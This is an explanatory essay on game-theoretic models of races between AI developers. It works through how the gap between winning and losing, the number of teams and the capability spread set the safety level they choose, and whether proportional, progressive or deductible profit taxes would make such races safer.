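# Prize size and safety in models of AI development races, and what a profit tax would change

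## Race models, prizes and profit taxes: the background

A race model is a mathematical game in which several teams compete to build a powerful AI first, and each chooses how much safety to give up for speed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, set out a simple version, and economists have since built more elaborate ones. In many of these models, teams take fewer precautions when the gap between the winner's payoff and the losers' is larger. If real AI companies behave the same way, a government might make the race safer by taxing the winner's profits. Whether this would work depends a good deal on the design of the tax and on how much the companies themselves would lose in a disaster.

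### Two teams and a shortcut

Suppose two companies, A and B, are each trying to build a very powerful AI. The winner will earn a prize of $100 billion if nothing goes wrong. The loser will earn $20 billion from lesser products. The $80 billion difference is called the absolute gap. The dollar amounts are illustrative, but the rules of the game come from Armstrong and colleagues.

Each company picks a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution), which is the probability that its AI causes no disaster if it wins. Precautions take time, so a company's score in the race is its capability minus its safety level, and the higher score wins. Each company's capability is a random number between zero and an upper limit μ, the capability range, which is 1 in this example. A small reduction in safety can decide the race when μ is small, but it matters less when μ is large because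 differences in capability tend to be larger. Neither company knows its own capability or its rival's when it chooses its safety level.

A disaster harms everyone, so if the winner's AI fails, both companies get nothing. The risk of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level, because the winner's system arrives first. The loser's own caution therefore doesn't protect it.

Now suppose both companies start at full safety. Each has an even chance of winning, no disaster can happen, and each has an expected payoff of $60 billion. If Company A lowers its safety level to 0.9, its chance of finishing first rises from 50 to 59.5 percent, but it then has a one-in-ten chance of disaster if it wins. Its expected payoff still rises to about $61.7 billion, so it makes the change. Company B is still fully safe, and its expected payoff falls to about $51.2 billion. B can raise that to $54 billion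 by also lowering its safety level to 0.9, and does. The companies have even odds again, but each now expects $6 billion less than at the start.

A then has the same reason to trim its safety again, and so does B after it. Giving up one percentage point of safety raises a company's chance of winning by about one percentage point. At full safety, that is worth about $0.8 billion, one percent of the $80 billion gap. It also adds one percentage point of disaster risk in the half of cases where the company would have won anyway, which costs about $0.5 billion. As safety falls, the cost stays the same but the gain shrinks, because a win at lower safety is less likely to pay off. The gain equals the cost at a safety level of 0.625, and trimming below that level loses money.

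Such a resting point is called a Nash equilibrium, or simply an equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which no team gains by changing its own choice alone. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might get there by gradually cutting safety in response to each other's cuts. An equilibrium need not be good for anybody. In this one the world faces a 37.5 percent chance of disaster, and each company expects $37.5 billion where it could have had $60 billion. Both would prefer to return to full safety together, but neither would gain by returning alone.

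### What company heads say about slowing down

Some heads of AI companies describe their position in much these terms. Asked at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 whether he would back a pause that every competitor joined, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" (Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026). In September Amodei called for slower development of AI capabilities, and Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk voiced support (Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, 2026). Some critics of the idea respond that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies.

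The two papers by Fudenberg and Koh, economists at MIT and Columbia, keep the rivals, the prize and the risk of disaster from the simple race model but remove the finishing line. Two firms develop their technology over time, and each earns a stream of profit that rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's, so the prize is the extra profit from being ahead. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Its hazard is the rate per unit of time at which it occurs, given that it has not occurred yet.

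In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can never restart. When the hazard is low compared with the profit from pressing on, a firm presses on whatever its rival does. When the hazard is high, it prefers to stop if, and only if, its rival stops too. Companies A and B are in the first case, since A starts cutting safety while B is still fully safe. What Hassabis and Amodei said in January fits the second case better, though public remarks are weak evidence of which case their companies are in. The two cases call for different policies, because a firm that would stop if its rival stopped needs reassurance that the rival will stop, while A and B need something that changes their payoffs or limits what they can do.

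A race can also have more than one equilibrium. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, each firm chooses its speed at every moment and may pause and resume, while safety research and institutions advance at a fixed rate. Disaster is possible only when the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of this safety progress. At low hazard, racing at full speed is an equilibrium and lasting joint restraint is not, while at high hazard the reverse is true. In between, both are equilibria, and the payoffs alone do not determine which one the firms reach.

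### What the prize stands for

In practice, the prize lies mostly in the future. According to *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a survey of options from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. Such a company stands to win a market position that will bring in large profits later, and investors already pay for a share of that prospect when they buy its stock. *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left*, an LPE Project article in favor of taxing AI companies in stock, gives an estimate of $7 trillion for half of the equity in the largest AI companies. This figure is far from a measure of the gap between winning and losing, because it covers several companies and the value of each includes whatever it would still earn after losing.

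The loser's payoff is what a company keeps if a rival wins the race and no disaster follows, and it probably varies a great deal between companies. Ramzanali points out that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia already make large profits from selling the infrastructure behind AI and the products that distribute it. Such a company could lose the race and remain very rich. A specialist developer that depends on expectations for its next model might be left with little, so the absolute gap between its payoffs from winning and losing would be wider even if the prize were the same for both.

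Most of the prize is future profit, so a tax on AI profits can lower the value of winning years before anyone pays it. Investors value a company by the profits they expect it to keep after tax, and the value of winning falls once they believe the tax will be in force when the profits come. It changes little if they expect a later legislature to repeal the tax.

### Proportional and progressive taxes

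A proportional tax takes the same share, *t*, of every profit. Under a progressive tax, the average rate, which is the tax divided by the whole profit, rises with profit. The table compares a proportional tax of 25 percent with a progressive tax that takes 10 percent of the first $20 billion and 40 percent of the rest.

| Profit before tax | Proportional tax (average rate) | Kept | Progressive tax (average rate) | Kept |
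|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $5 billion (25%) | $15 billion | $2 billion (10%) | $18 billion |
| $50 billion | $12.5 billion (25%) | $37.5 billion | $14 billion (28%) | $36 billion |
| $100 billion | $25 billion (25%) | $75 billion | $34 billion (34%) | $66 billion |

A tax can be progressive with only one rate. If a government exempts the first $20 billion of profit and taxes the rest at 40 percent, a company with $20 billion in profit pays nothing and a company with $100 billion pays $32 billion, an average rate of 32 percent. Taxes on "excess" or "windfall" profits usually work roughly this way. Some, however, define excess profit as profit above a normal return on capital, so a very large company with a great deal of capital may owe little.

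Companies also do not always pay the statutory rate. The US federal corporate income tax is nominally proportional, with a single rate of 21 percent. Ramzanali cites estimates of the effective rate, after deductions and credits, of 7.9 percent for Alphabet, 3.6 percent for Meta, 2.4 percent for Microsoft and 1.4 percent for Amazon. Any calculation of how a profit tax would affect a race assumes that companies cannot avoid the tax on this scale.

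### Proposals to tax AI profits

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have enacted a tax aimed specifically at AI profits. The closest formal proposal is a US Senate bill, the Make AI Work for Americans Act (*Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share*, 2026), which Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced on September 24. One of its three new taxes would fall on the "excess profits" of AI firms. The bill had no co-sponsors when Roll Call covered it (*Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'*, 2026).

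Other proposals tax something other than AI developers' profits. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill of June 2026 would impose a one-time tax of 50 percent on large AI companies, payable in stock. In a speech quoted in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity*, Sanders said the tax was "not on the profits." In a race, however, it would work much like a profit tax, because a government that owns half the shares has a claim on half of whatever the company later pays out, whether it wins or loses. A House bill from Representative Greg Casar would tax tokens, the small units of data that AI models process, as Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. That would raise the cost of using AI and affect the prize only indirectly. South Korea's government has called for a way to share its chipmakers' excess profits, according to Jung (2026),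 in *Should chip tax bonanza be shared with workers, society?*, but those companies supply the competitors in the race and are not developing the AI themselves.

Supporters of these measures mostly want money for displaced workers or a public share in the gains. The idea that a profit tax might make AI development safer needs a separate argument.

### The argument under test

The argument has three premises.

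1. A wider gap between winning and losing makes teams cut safety.
2. A tax on profits narrows the gap.
3. The gap that the tax narrows is the gap that governs the teams' behavior.

Together they imply that a profit tax makes teams safer, at least where they have been cutting safety in the first place.

The example of A and B helps show why a wide gap between the winner's and loser's payoffs is dangerous. If the prize stays at $100 billion but the loser's payoff rises from $20 billion to $60 billion, the gap shrinks from $80 billion to $40 billion. At full safety, one extra percentage point in the chance of winning is then worth only about $0.4 billion, while the added risk still costs $0.5 billion. Neither company makes the first cut in safety, so the race stays safe even though the prize is as large as before.

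The proportional tax in the table would leave the winner with $75 billion and the loser with $15 billion, reducing the absolute gap between them from $80 billion to $60 billion. The progressive tax would reduce it to $48 billion. These figures assume that the tax authority can find the profits. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, Gordon and Patel warn that windfall profits are hard to capture in today's tax system and that any real revenue may be years away. That delay is a serious problem for a tax meant to fund programs, but less so for one meant to change what companies expect from winning. The figures also don't show where the money goes afterwards. The same question arises for the Windfall Clause, a proposal under which AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any extreme profits.

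The main difficulty is the claim that the gap a tax narrows is the one that governs behavior. The argument needs "gap" to mean the same thing in all three premises, and it may not. Company A weighed the $80 billion it would gain by beating B against what it would lose in a disaster, and a profit tax changes both amounts. Armstrong and colleagues therefore use a relative gap they call enmity, which is the gap between winning and losing as a share of the gap between winning and disaster. A tax might shrink the absolute gap by billions of dollars but shrink the relative gap much less. Some of what people hope to gain from winning, such as prestige or a national lead, also can't be taxed.

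Tax economists give another reason to doubt that a profit tax would change how AI companies behave. Gordon and Patel say that a windfall profit tax would not discourage the use of AI, because taxing a true windfall does not reduce the investment behind it. The Tax Foundation's analysts, whom Leddy quotes, likewise favor taxing profits from AI as a way to capture its gains without harming US competitiveness. Both treat it as a merit of profit taxes that companies go on doing what they would have done anyway, which would be a defect for someone who hopes that a tax will make companies more careful. However, their argument is about whether a firm invests, and it does not settle how much risk a firm will take to finish ahead of a rival.

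## How the gap between winning and losing sets the safety level

The race between Companies A and B is one case of a more general model, which Armstrong and colleagues released as a technical report in 2013 and published in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016. The model calculates the safety level from how many teams there are, how widely their capabilities vary, and how losing compares with winning and with a disaster, without using the size of the prize.

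### Solving the model

The rules are the same as for A and B, but with *n* teams. Each team has a capability *c*, with every value from 0 to μ equally likely, and a score of *c* − *s*. A team now gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 in a disaster, where *e* is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 finds a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

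In the simplest version of the race model, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, because organizations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. The assumption fits today's companies less well, since they can at least test each other's released models. In the race model, teams that know more about capabilities are never safer than teams that know less.

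Suppose every team has chosen the same safety level *s*, so each wins with probability 1/*n*. Now one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, which raises its score by ε. This changes the outcome only if the team would otherwise have finished less than ε behind its best rival. Whatever that rival's capability, the chance that the team's own capability falls within ε below it is ε/μ. So the cut raises the team's chance of winning by ε/μ, however many rivals it has.

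Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* on average. If the team wins, it gets an average of *s*, ignoring the tiny cut in its own safety. If the rival wins, its AI is safe with probability *s* and the team then gets 1 − *e*, for an average of *s*(1 − *e*). The expected gain from the cut is therefore ε*se*/μ.

The team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*. In those races, the probability that its AI causes a disaster is now higher by ε, and a disaster wipes out a payoff of 1. The added risk therefore lowers the team's expected payoff by ε/*n*.

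The team stops cutting where the two are equal, at *se*/μ = 1/*n*. Solving for *s* gives

*s* = μ / (*en*),

with a maximum of 1. If μ is at least as large as *en*, the first cut is not worth making and every team stays at full safety.

With two teams and a capability range of 1, the formula becomes *s* = 1/(2*e*). At an enmity of 1, the safety level is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. At 0.8, as with Companies A and B, the chance is 37.5 percent. At 0.5 or below, it is zero.

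The same reduction in enmity can therefore lower the risk by very different amounts. Lowering enmity from 1 to 0.9 cuts the risk from 50 percent to about 44 percent, while lowering it from 0.6 to 0.5 cuts the risk from about 17 percent to zero.

### What enmity measures

Armstrong and colleagues set the payoff from a safe win at 1 and the payoff in a disaster at 0. To use their formula with dollars, let *W* be what a team gets if it wins safely, *L* what it gets if a rival wins safely, and *D* what it gets in a disaster. Subtracting *D* from each payoff and dividing by *W* − *D* turns winning into 1, disaster into 0 and losing into (*L* − *D*)/(*W* − *D*). The model's name for this last quantity is 1 − *e*, so

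*e* = (*W* − *L*) / (*W* − *D*).

The numerator of the enmity ratio is the absolute gap between winning and losing. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) explain in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that an enmity of 0.4 means a rival's win is 40 percent as bad as a disaster.

The table applies the formula to several versions of the race between A and B. The capability range is 1 in every version, and the dollar amounts, in billions, are illustrative.

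| Version of the race | Win | Lose | Disaster | Absolute gap | Enmity | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 20 | 0 | 80 | 0.80 | 37.5% |
| Every payoff doubled | 200 | 40 | 0 | 160 | 0.80 | 37.5% |
| Only the prize doubled | 200 | 20 | 0 | 180 | 0.90 | 44.4% |
| Only the prize multiplied by ten | 1,000 | 20 | 0 | 980 | 0.98 | 49.0% |
| Disaster also destroys $60 billion of existing business | 100 | 20 | −60 | 80 | 0.50 | 0% |

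Doubling every payoff doubles the absolute gap but doesn't change the safety level, because each team has twice as much to lose from a cut in safety as well as twice as much to gain. A larger prize makes the race more dangerous only if the loser's payoff doesn't grow in proportion. Even then the effect is limited, because enmity cannot rise above 1 as long as losing is no worse than a disaster. Multiplying the prize by ten adds less than 12 percentage points to the risk of disaster.

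Short descriptions of the model tend to leave out that the value of arriving first is measured relative to the harm a disaster would do. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) says that Armstrong and colleagues show "how the value of arriving first can weaken safety incentives." This is right if "value" has that relative meaning, but wrong if it means a sum of money.

The last row of the table has the same absolute gap as the first but no risk. The companies in it have something to lose besides the prize, and that is enough to keep them careful. Only a company's own loss counts. A disaster might do trillions of dollars of damage to everyone else, but if a company would lose only its hopes of winning, *D* is zero for that company and its enmity stays high. The model also covers disasters that society survives. Bova and colleagues mention widespread damage to infrastructure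 from which society eventually recovers. The payoffs would still fit the model if, for instance, governments responded by banning the technology.

The word "enmity" is misleading because it suggests hostility. During the Second World War, physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere or the oceans. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, quotes the memoir of Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, who thought it better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending human life. Few rivals have been more hostile, but someone who strictly held Compton's view would have an enmity close to zero, because they would consider extinction so much worse than defeat. Compton later settled on a maximum acceptable risk of about three in a million, and the project went ahead. Two start-ups on good terms could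 have an enmity of 1 if coming second would leave either of them with nothing.

### Whether other models also use the relative gap

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that can either pause the development of superintelligence or race toward it and accept a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if they win. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 minus the "winner's advantage," and a catastrophe is worth −*C*. Enmity in this model is the winner's advantage divided by 1 + *C*, and the conditions for pausing depend on the winner's advantage and *C* only through that ratio.

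Suppose two states are evenly matched, and either would win about 82 percent of the time if it raced while the other paused. If the winner takes everything, a mutual pause is stable once the harm from a catastrophe is about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. If the loser keeps 30 percent of the value of winning, that threshold falls to about 0.8 times. Both thresholds correspond to an enmity of 0.39. Racing remains a possible equilibrium until enmity falls to about 0.10, so the states could settle on either outcome between these values. A narrower gap between winning and losing therefore makes a pause possible but doesn't guarantee it.

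The older model already covers cases where the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the value of winning, because a worse disaster appears in it as lower enmity. Roussel and colleagues present such cases as a departure from that model, but their more important change is to replace a sliding scale of safety with a choice between two policies, which creates the second equilibrium.

The scale of the payoffs also makes no difference in *Racing to Ruin*, where firms can stop for good. Fudenberg and Koh show that, if each firm can see at once when the other stops, both will have stopped by the point where the percentage gain in profit from going further no longer exceeds the risk of disaster. Suppose another month of development would raise a firm's future profits by 2 percent while its rival stood still, but carry a 1 percent chance of disaster. The firm would want to continue. Doubling all profits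 would change neither percentage, so the firm would make the same choice.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats the race to artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as a contest to move first, and finds that the harm from a shared catastrophe cancels out of the conditions that determine the equilibrium. This makes sense for a player who expects the rival to go ahead regardless, since waiting would not prevent the catastrophe. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, a team's own precautions make a disaster less likely whenever that team wins, so the harm from a disaster still affects its choices. Company heads who believe that their caution would only hand the same risk to someone less careful are closer to the players in the 2025 model, and the prospect of a worse disaster would not give them a reason to slow down.

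### The capability range and the number of teams

The safety level in the formula is proportional to μ, the range of the teams' capabilities. With two teams and an enmity of 0.8, a range of 0.5 gives a 69 percent chance of disaster, while a range of 1.6 reduces the chance to zero. Bova and colleagues interpret μ as the difficulty of building the AI compared with the difficulty of making it safe. If building it is harder, skill decides the race and cutting corners gains little.

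Armstrong and colleagues doubt that anyone can do much about μ, since the technology largely determines it. They suggest steering research toward approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage. They are more hopeful about enmity, which they think groups could reduce by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging their projects.

More teams make the race more dangerous. At an enmity of 0.8 and a capability range of 1, the risk is 37.5 percent with two teams, 58 percent with three and 75 percent with five. Enmity would have to fall to 0.2 before five teams all stayed at full safety. Cutting safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has, but a team with more rivals is less likely to win, and so less likely to be the one whose AI fails.

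In Polborn's model, by contrast, adding players lowers the risk. Every player ends up with a working technology, and the least careful player sets the risk for everyone. A player who takes more risk than the rest can therefore cause a catastrophe without winning anything. Adding rivals does not reduce that danger to the player, but it does reduce the benefit of taking the extra risk, because a small advantage is less likely to beat a large field. When the prize is a tenth as large as the loss from a catastrophe and a technological advantage is moderately decisive, the risk in the safest equilibrium is 6.7 percent with two players and 4.5 percent with five. If the advantage is ten times as decisive, the figures are about 42 and 32 percent.

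A later paper co-written by Polborn, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), supports Armstrong and colleagues. In its model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total, more of it goes to speed. The firms may race even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. They would do so "because other firms are racing," as Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, and a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part.

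Which result applies depends largely on who can cause the disaster. If the first company to build a transformative AI ends the race, only its precautions matter, and adding competitors increases the danger. If several companies have powerful systems at the same time, any of them might cause the disaster. The second case is closer to the market in 2026, although most race models are about a more powerful system that nobody has built yet.

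Like the others, Polborn finds that a larger gap between winning and losing raises the risk. In his moderately decisive case with two players, doubling the prize raises it from 6.7 to 12 percent. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but Polborn lets players value the prize differently and finds that only the player who values it most affects the equilibrium. Everyone else matches that player's level of risk, because holding back would reduce their chance of winning without making the world any safer. Narrowing the gap for every company except the one that values winning most would therefore not reduce the risk.

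### Changing the rules of the race

Several of the model's other assumptions are plainly unrealistic. Relaxing them changes the amount of risk a lot, but the link between the gap and safety mostly remains.

In the original rules, the loser's precautions don't affect the risk. But real rivals may all run dangerous tests during the race, and Roussel and colleagues point out that a loser might still build its own system. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, study a version in which both sides' safety levels contribute to the outcome. If the two count equally, their formula raises the risk for Companies A and B from 37.5 to 62.5 percent. When a company wins, its own safety cut now does only half as much harm. The cut also does harm when the company loses, but the company then has less at stake. Overall, cutting safety hurts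 the company less than before, so both companies cut more. Even an enmity of 0.5, which was previously low enough for full safety, now leaves a 25 percent risk.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also replace the rule that the highest score always wins with decisiveness, a measure of how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. If a lead of 0.1 gives a 62 percent chance of winning instead of certainty, the risk for A and B falls from 37.5 to about 14 percent, because cutting corners is less rewarding when luck affects who wins. Below full safety, the safety level still falls as enmity rises, in the same proportion as before.

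They see signs of this in the history of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb would work, and the United States was spending heavily to build one. The example is suggestive at best, since publishing results is a poor measure of caution and the war had also changed a great deal by then.

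A more serious objection is that teams in the model choose their safety level only once. Real companies can watch each other, slow down and change their minds, and a company might become much more careful as its systems get close to being dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh note that teams cannot observe or coordinate with a rival in a model with a single choice. In their own models, teams that can do so can sometimes sustain restraint that a one-time choice would rule out.

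The gap still matters when teams can wait. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, two states learn more about a risky technology over time and decide in each period whether to use it. If they are only moderately hostile, the state that is behind does not use a risky version unless it catches up. If they are very hostile, the state that is behind uses a risky version as long as it is not far behind. So a wide gap can still lead to recklessness, but which team is reckless, and when, depends on their positions in the race.

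The scoring rule also assumes that every precaution slows a team down. With ordinary products, precautions often help win customers. Carmakers advertise their airbags, and a software company with a record of security failures loses business. A team that gains customers by being careful has less reason to cut safety, whatever the gap between winning and losing. This incentive probably helps most with failures that customers notice early, and least with a disaster that nobody sees coming until the race is over.

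Finally, Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. The algebra still works for these values. For example, with two teams and a capability range of 1, an enmity of 1.5 would give a safety level of one third. The omission hardly matters for companies, since it is hard to imagine a board that would rather see its business destroyed than come second. But a government that expected a rival's victory to mean its own destruction might prefer a disaster.

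## When a proportional tax narrows the gap and when it does not

Under a proportional tax at rate *t*, the winner and the loser each keep 1 − *t* of what they earned, so the absolute gap between them shrinks by the fraction *t*. In the race between Companies A and B, a 50 percent tax leaves the winner with $50 billion and the loser with $10 billion, which reduces the gap from $80 billion to $40 billion.

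However, the safety level depends on enmity, the ratio of that gap to the difference between winning and a disaster, and a profit tax usually shrinks both. Enmity can fall, stay the same or rise, depending on how much each shrinks. Armstrong and colleagues did not study a tax, so the calculations below extend their model. These calculations leave out how the government spends the revenue, which can change the answer.

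### Four races under a 50 percent tax

Each of the four races in the table is between two companies. A company earns $100 billion if it wins safely, $20 billion if its rival does, and nothing after a disaster. The races differ in what else the companies care about that cannot be taxed. The capability range is 0.5, half its value in the original race. At a range of 1, an enmity of 0.40 already produces full safety, so a tax could not improve it.

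| Untaxed stakes | Enmity before tax | Enmity after tax | Risk before tax | Risk after tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80/100 = 0.80 | 40/50 = 0.80 | 69% | 69% |
| A disaster costs each company a further $100 billion | 80/200 = 0.40 | 40/150 = 0.27 | 37.5% | 6% |
| Any safe AI gives each company a benefit worth $100 billion | 80/200 = 0.40 | 40/150 = 0.27 | 37.5% | 6% |
| Only the winner gets a benefit worth $100 billion | 180/200 = 0.90 | 140/150 = 0.93 | 72% | 73% |

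When only profits are at stake, the tax halves every payoff, so each cut in safety is exactly as tempting as before.

Bova and colleagues also show, in their model of the Windfall Clause, that multiplying the winner's and the losers' payoffs by the same factor does not change the safety level. If the companies place no value on the causes that receive the money, a pledge to give away 90 percent of the prize makes them no more careful than a pledge of 10 percent.

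The tax works much better if a disaster would cost each company a further $100 billion that the tax doesn't reduce. This might be the value the owners place on their own lives or on staying out of prison. The tax then halves the value of beating the rival but leaves a disaster nearly as bad as before, so the risk falls from 37.5 percent to about 6 percent.

A benefit that every company gets from any safe AI gives them all the same reason for caution as an extra loss from a disaster would, because a disaster would take that benefit away. For example, if a powerful AI led to cures for common diseases, the owners of the losing company would benefit as much as the owners of the winning one.

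If only the winner gets fame and power, the tax makes the race slightly more dangerous, even though it takes $50 billion from the winner. The tax halves the money, some of which goes to the loser, but does not reduce the fame and power. These then make up a larger part of what the companies are competing for, so the loser gets a smaller share of the total.

### Payoffs that the tax does not scale

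Only the ratios between payoffs matter in this model, so halving everything taxable has the same effect as doubling everything untaxed. A company that faces a 50 percent tax and an untaxed disaster loss of $100 billion behaves like an untaxed company that would lose $200 billion in a disaster. In general, a tax at rate *t* has the same effect as multiplying every untaxed payoff by 1/(1 − *t*). The multiplier is 2 at 50 percent, 4 at 75 percent and 10 at 90 percent.

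To see which way enmity moves, split the payoffs into a taxable part and an untaxed part. Let *P* be the difference between winning and disaster in taxable profits, and let *e*ₚ be the enmity that those profits would produce by themselves. Let *U* and *e*ᵤ be the same two quantities for the untaxed stakes. Enmity after the tax is then

*e* = [(1 − *t*)*P* *e*ₚ + *U* *e*ᵤ] / [(1 − *t*)*P* + *U*].

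This is a weighted average of *e*ₚ and *e*ᵤ, and a higher tax rate moves weight from the profits to the untaxed stakes. The tax therefore lowers enmity if the untaxed stakes are less divisive than the profits, and raises it if they are more so. In the table, *e*ₚ is always 0.8. A loss that everyone suffers in a disaster has an *e*ᵤ of 0, because losing the race doesn't cause it. Fame that only the winner enjoys has an *e*ᵤ of 1.

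The people who run AI companies presumably have both kinds of stake. With profits of $100 billion and $20 billion, the tax makes the race safer unless the winner's untaxed rewards are worth more than four times the untaxed stakes that all the companies share. This condition seems to favor the tax, since most people would value surviving a disaster highly. But nobody has measured these quantities, and someone who thinks a disaster is very unlikely to harm them personally may have almost no shared stake.

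The tax's effect also depends on the size of the shared stake. If a disaster would cost each company only $10 billion beyond its profits, the 50 percent tax lowers the risk from about 66 to 62.5 percent. If it would cost them $220 billion or more, they choose full safety without any tax. The tax makes the most difference between these amounts, where companies have a lot to lose but not quite enough to stop them from racing.

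A low tax rate also achieves little. With an untaxed loss of $100 billion, a rate of about 55 percent is needed to bring both companies to full safety. A rate of 7.9 percent, the estimated effective rate of Alphabet's federal income tax, would lower the risk only from 37.5 to about 35 percent.

Which profits a tax covers can matter as much as its rate. Suppose a disaster would also destroy $60 billion of a company's existing business, such as its search engine or cloud services. Without a tax, enmity is 0.5 and the risk is 50 percent. A 50 percent tax on AI profits alone lowers the risk to about 31 percent, because the older business keeps its full value. A 50 percent tax on all the company's profits raises more money but leaves the risk at 50 percent, because it also halves the value of the older business and so gives the company less reason to be careful.

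### Deducting the cost of competing

The companies in these examples pay nothing to take part. Real companies spend heavily on research and hardware, and tax laws differ in how much of that spending companies can deduct. Economists often study such spending with the Tullock contest, a model that leaves out disasters and sets each rival's chance of winning equal to its share of total spending.

Suppose *N* rivals compete for a prize *V*. One of them spends *x* and the others together spend *Y*, so its expected profit is *Vx*/(*x* + *Y*) − *x*. An extra dollar raises its chance of winning by *Y*/(*x* + *Y*)². It stops adding dollars when that increase, multiplied by the prize, is worth exactly one dollar. If all the rivals spend the same amount, then *Y* = (*N* − 1)*x*, and solving for *x* gives

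*x* = (*N* − 1)*V* / *N*².

When three rivals compete for a $90 billion prize, each spends $20 billion. Each has a one-in-three chance of winning, worth $30 billion, so each expects a profit of $10 billion. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) gives a more general formula for expected profit at different levels of decisiveness. Spending rises in proportion to decisiveness, and at 1.5 times the standard level the three rivals together spend the whole $90 billion and expect no profit.

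If the government takes half of the prize and allows no deductions, the rivals compete for $45 billion, and each spends $10 billion instead of $20 billion. If the government instead lets them deduct their spending, and refunds losers half of what they spent, the tax halves each rival's expected profit at every level of spending. The level that gave the highest profit before the tax still does, so each rival still spends $20 billion.

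The reduction can be larger if each additional unit of effort costs a company more than the last. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) works through a case in which cost rises with the square of effort. In that case, halving the prize halves everyone's effort and cuts the cost of that effort to a quarter.

Glazer and Konrad (1999), in *Taxation of rent-seeking activities*, identified conditions under which a tax on a contest doesn't reduce effort, and conditions under which it raises revenue without lowering the firms' profits. The more decisive contest above shows how a tax can leave profits unchanged. The rivals spend the whole prize and expect no profit. After a 50 percent tax on the prize, they spend the remaining $45 billion and still expect no profit. The government collects $45 billion that they would otherwise have spent trying to outdo each other.

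Deductions also affect when companies deploy their systems. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models two players deciding when to deploy an AI whose value changes over time. Deploying costs *I*, the AI is safe with probability π, and the player that follows gets a share *S* of its value. Each player is willing to go first once the value reaches *I*/[(1 − 2*S*)π]. If deployment costs $30 billion, the AI has an even chance of being safe and the follower gets a fifth of the value, that threshold is $100 billion. A 50 percent tax would double the threshold to $200 billion if companies could not deduct the cost of deployment, but would leave it at $100 billion if they could fully deduct it. A higher threshold should delay deployment, and in this model more time spent on safety research makes the AI more likely to be safe.

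An untaxed disaster loss would not help here as it does in the race model, because a shared disaster does not affect the threshold with or without a tax. A penalty that only the deploying company pays would raise the threshold. The paper proposes that developers post money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy an unsafe system. In the example, an expected penalty of $10 billion raises the threshold from $100 billion to about $133 billion. Adding a 50 percent profit tax raises it to about $167 billion if the company can't deduct the penalty, but leaves it at about $133 billion if it can.

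### Why a pure profit tax is neutral, and where neutrality fails

A tax with full deductions can leave a company's decisions unchanged. Boadway, Sato and Tremblay (2016), in *Cash-Flow Business Taxation Revisited*, trace this result to a 1948 paper by Brown on cash-flow taxes, which fall on the money a business takes in minus the money it pays out. A company deducts each investment at once, and if it pays out more than it takes in that year, the government pays the company. At a rate of 50 percent, the government in effect puts up half of every investment and takes half of every return. A company that would have spent $10 billion to get back $12 billion now spends $5 billion of its own to get back $6 billion, and still wants to go ahead.

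Economists call such a tax neutral. *«Neutral» Profit Taxation, Risk Taking and Optimal Profit Taxation* (1982) explains the term narrowly, as meaning that the tax does not affect marginal investment and financing decisions except through interest rates. The idea extends to safety in the race where only profits are at stake. In that race, the government takes half of what a company gains by beating its rival and bears half of what it loses in a disaster.

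A proportional profit tax is neutral only if the government shares losses as fully as it shares profits. It can do this without paying cash immediately, for instance by letting companies carry unused deductions forward with interest. According to Boadway and colleagues, the tax stays neutral even if companies might go bankrupt, provided the government refunds the unused deductions of those that fail. But prominent proposals for cash-flow taxes in Britain and the United States did not include refunds for companies that wind up. Sinn (1987) observed that corporate tax laws don't offer unlimited relief for losses, and the Centre for Independent Studies (2025), an Australian think tank, argues that no government could credibly promise it. Norway's tax on offshore petroleum, which Boadway and colleagues describe as having full loss relief, suggests that the think tank's claim is too strong.

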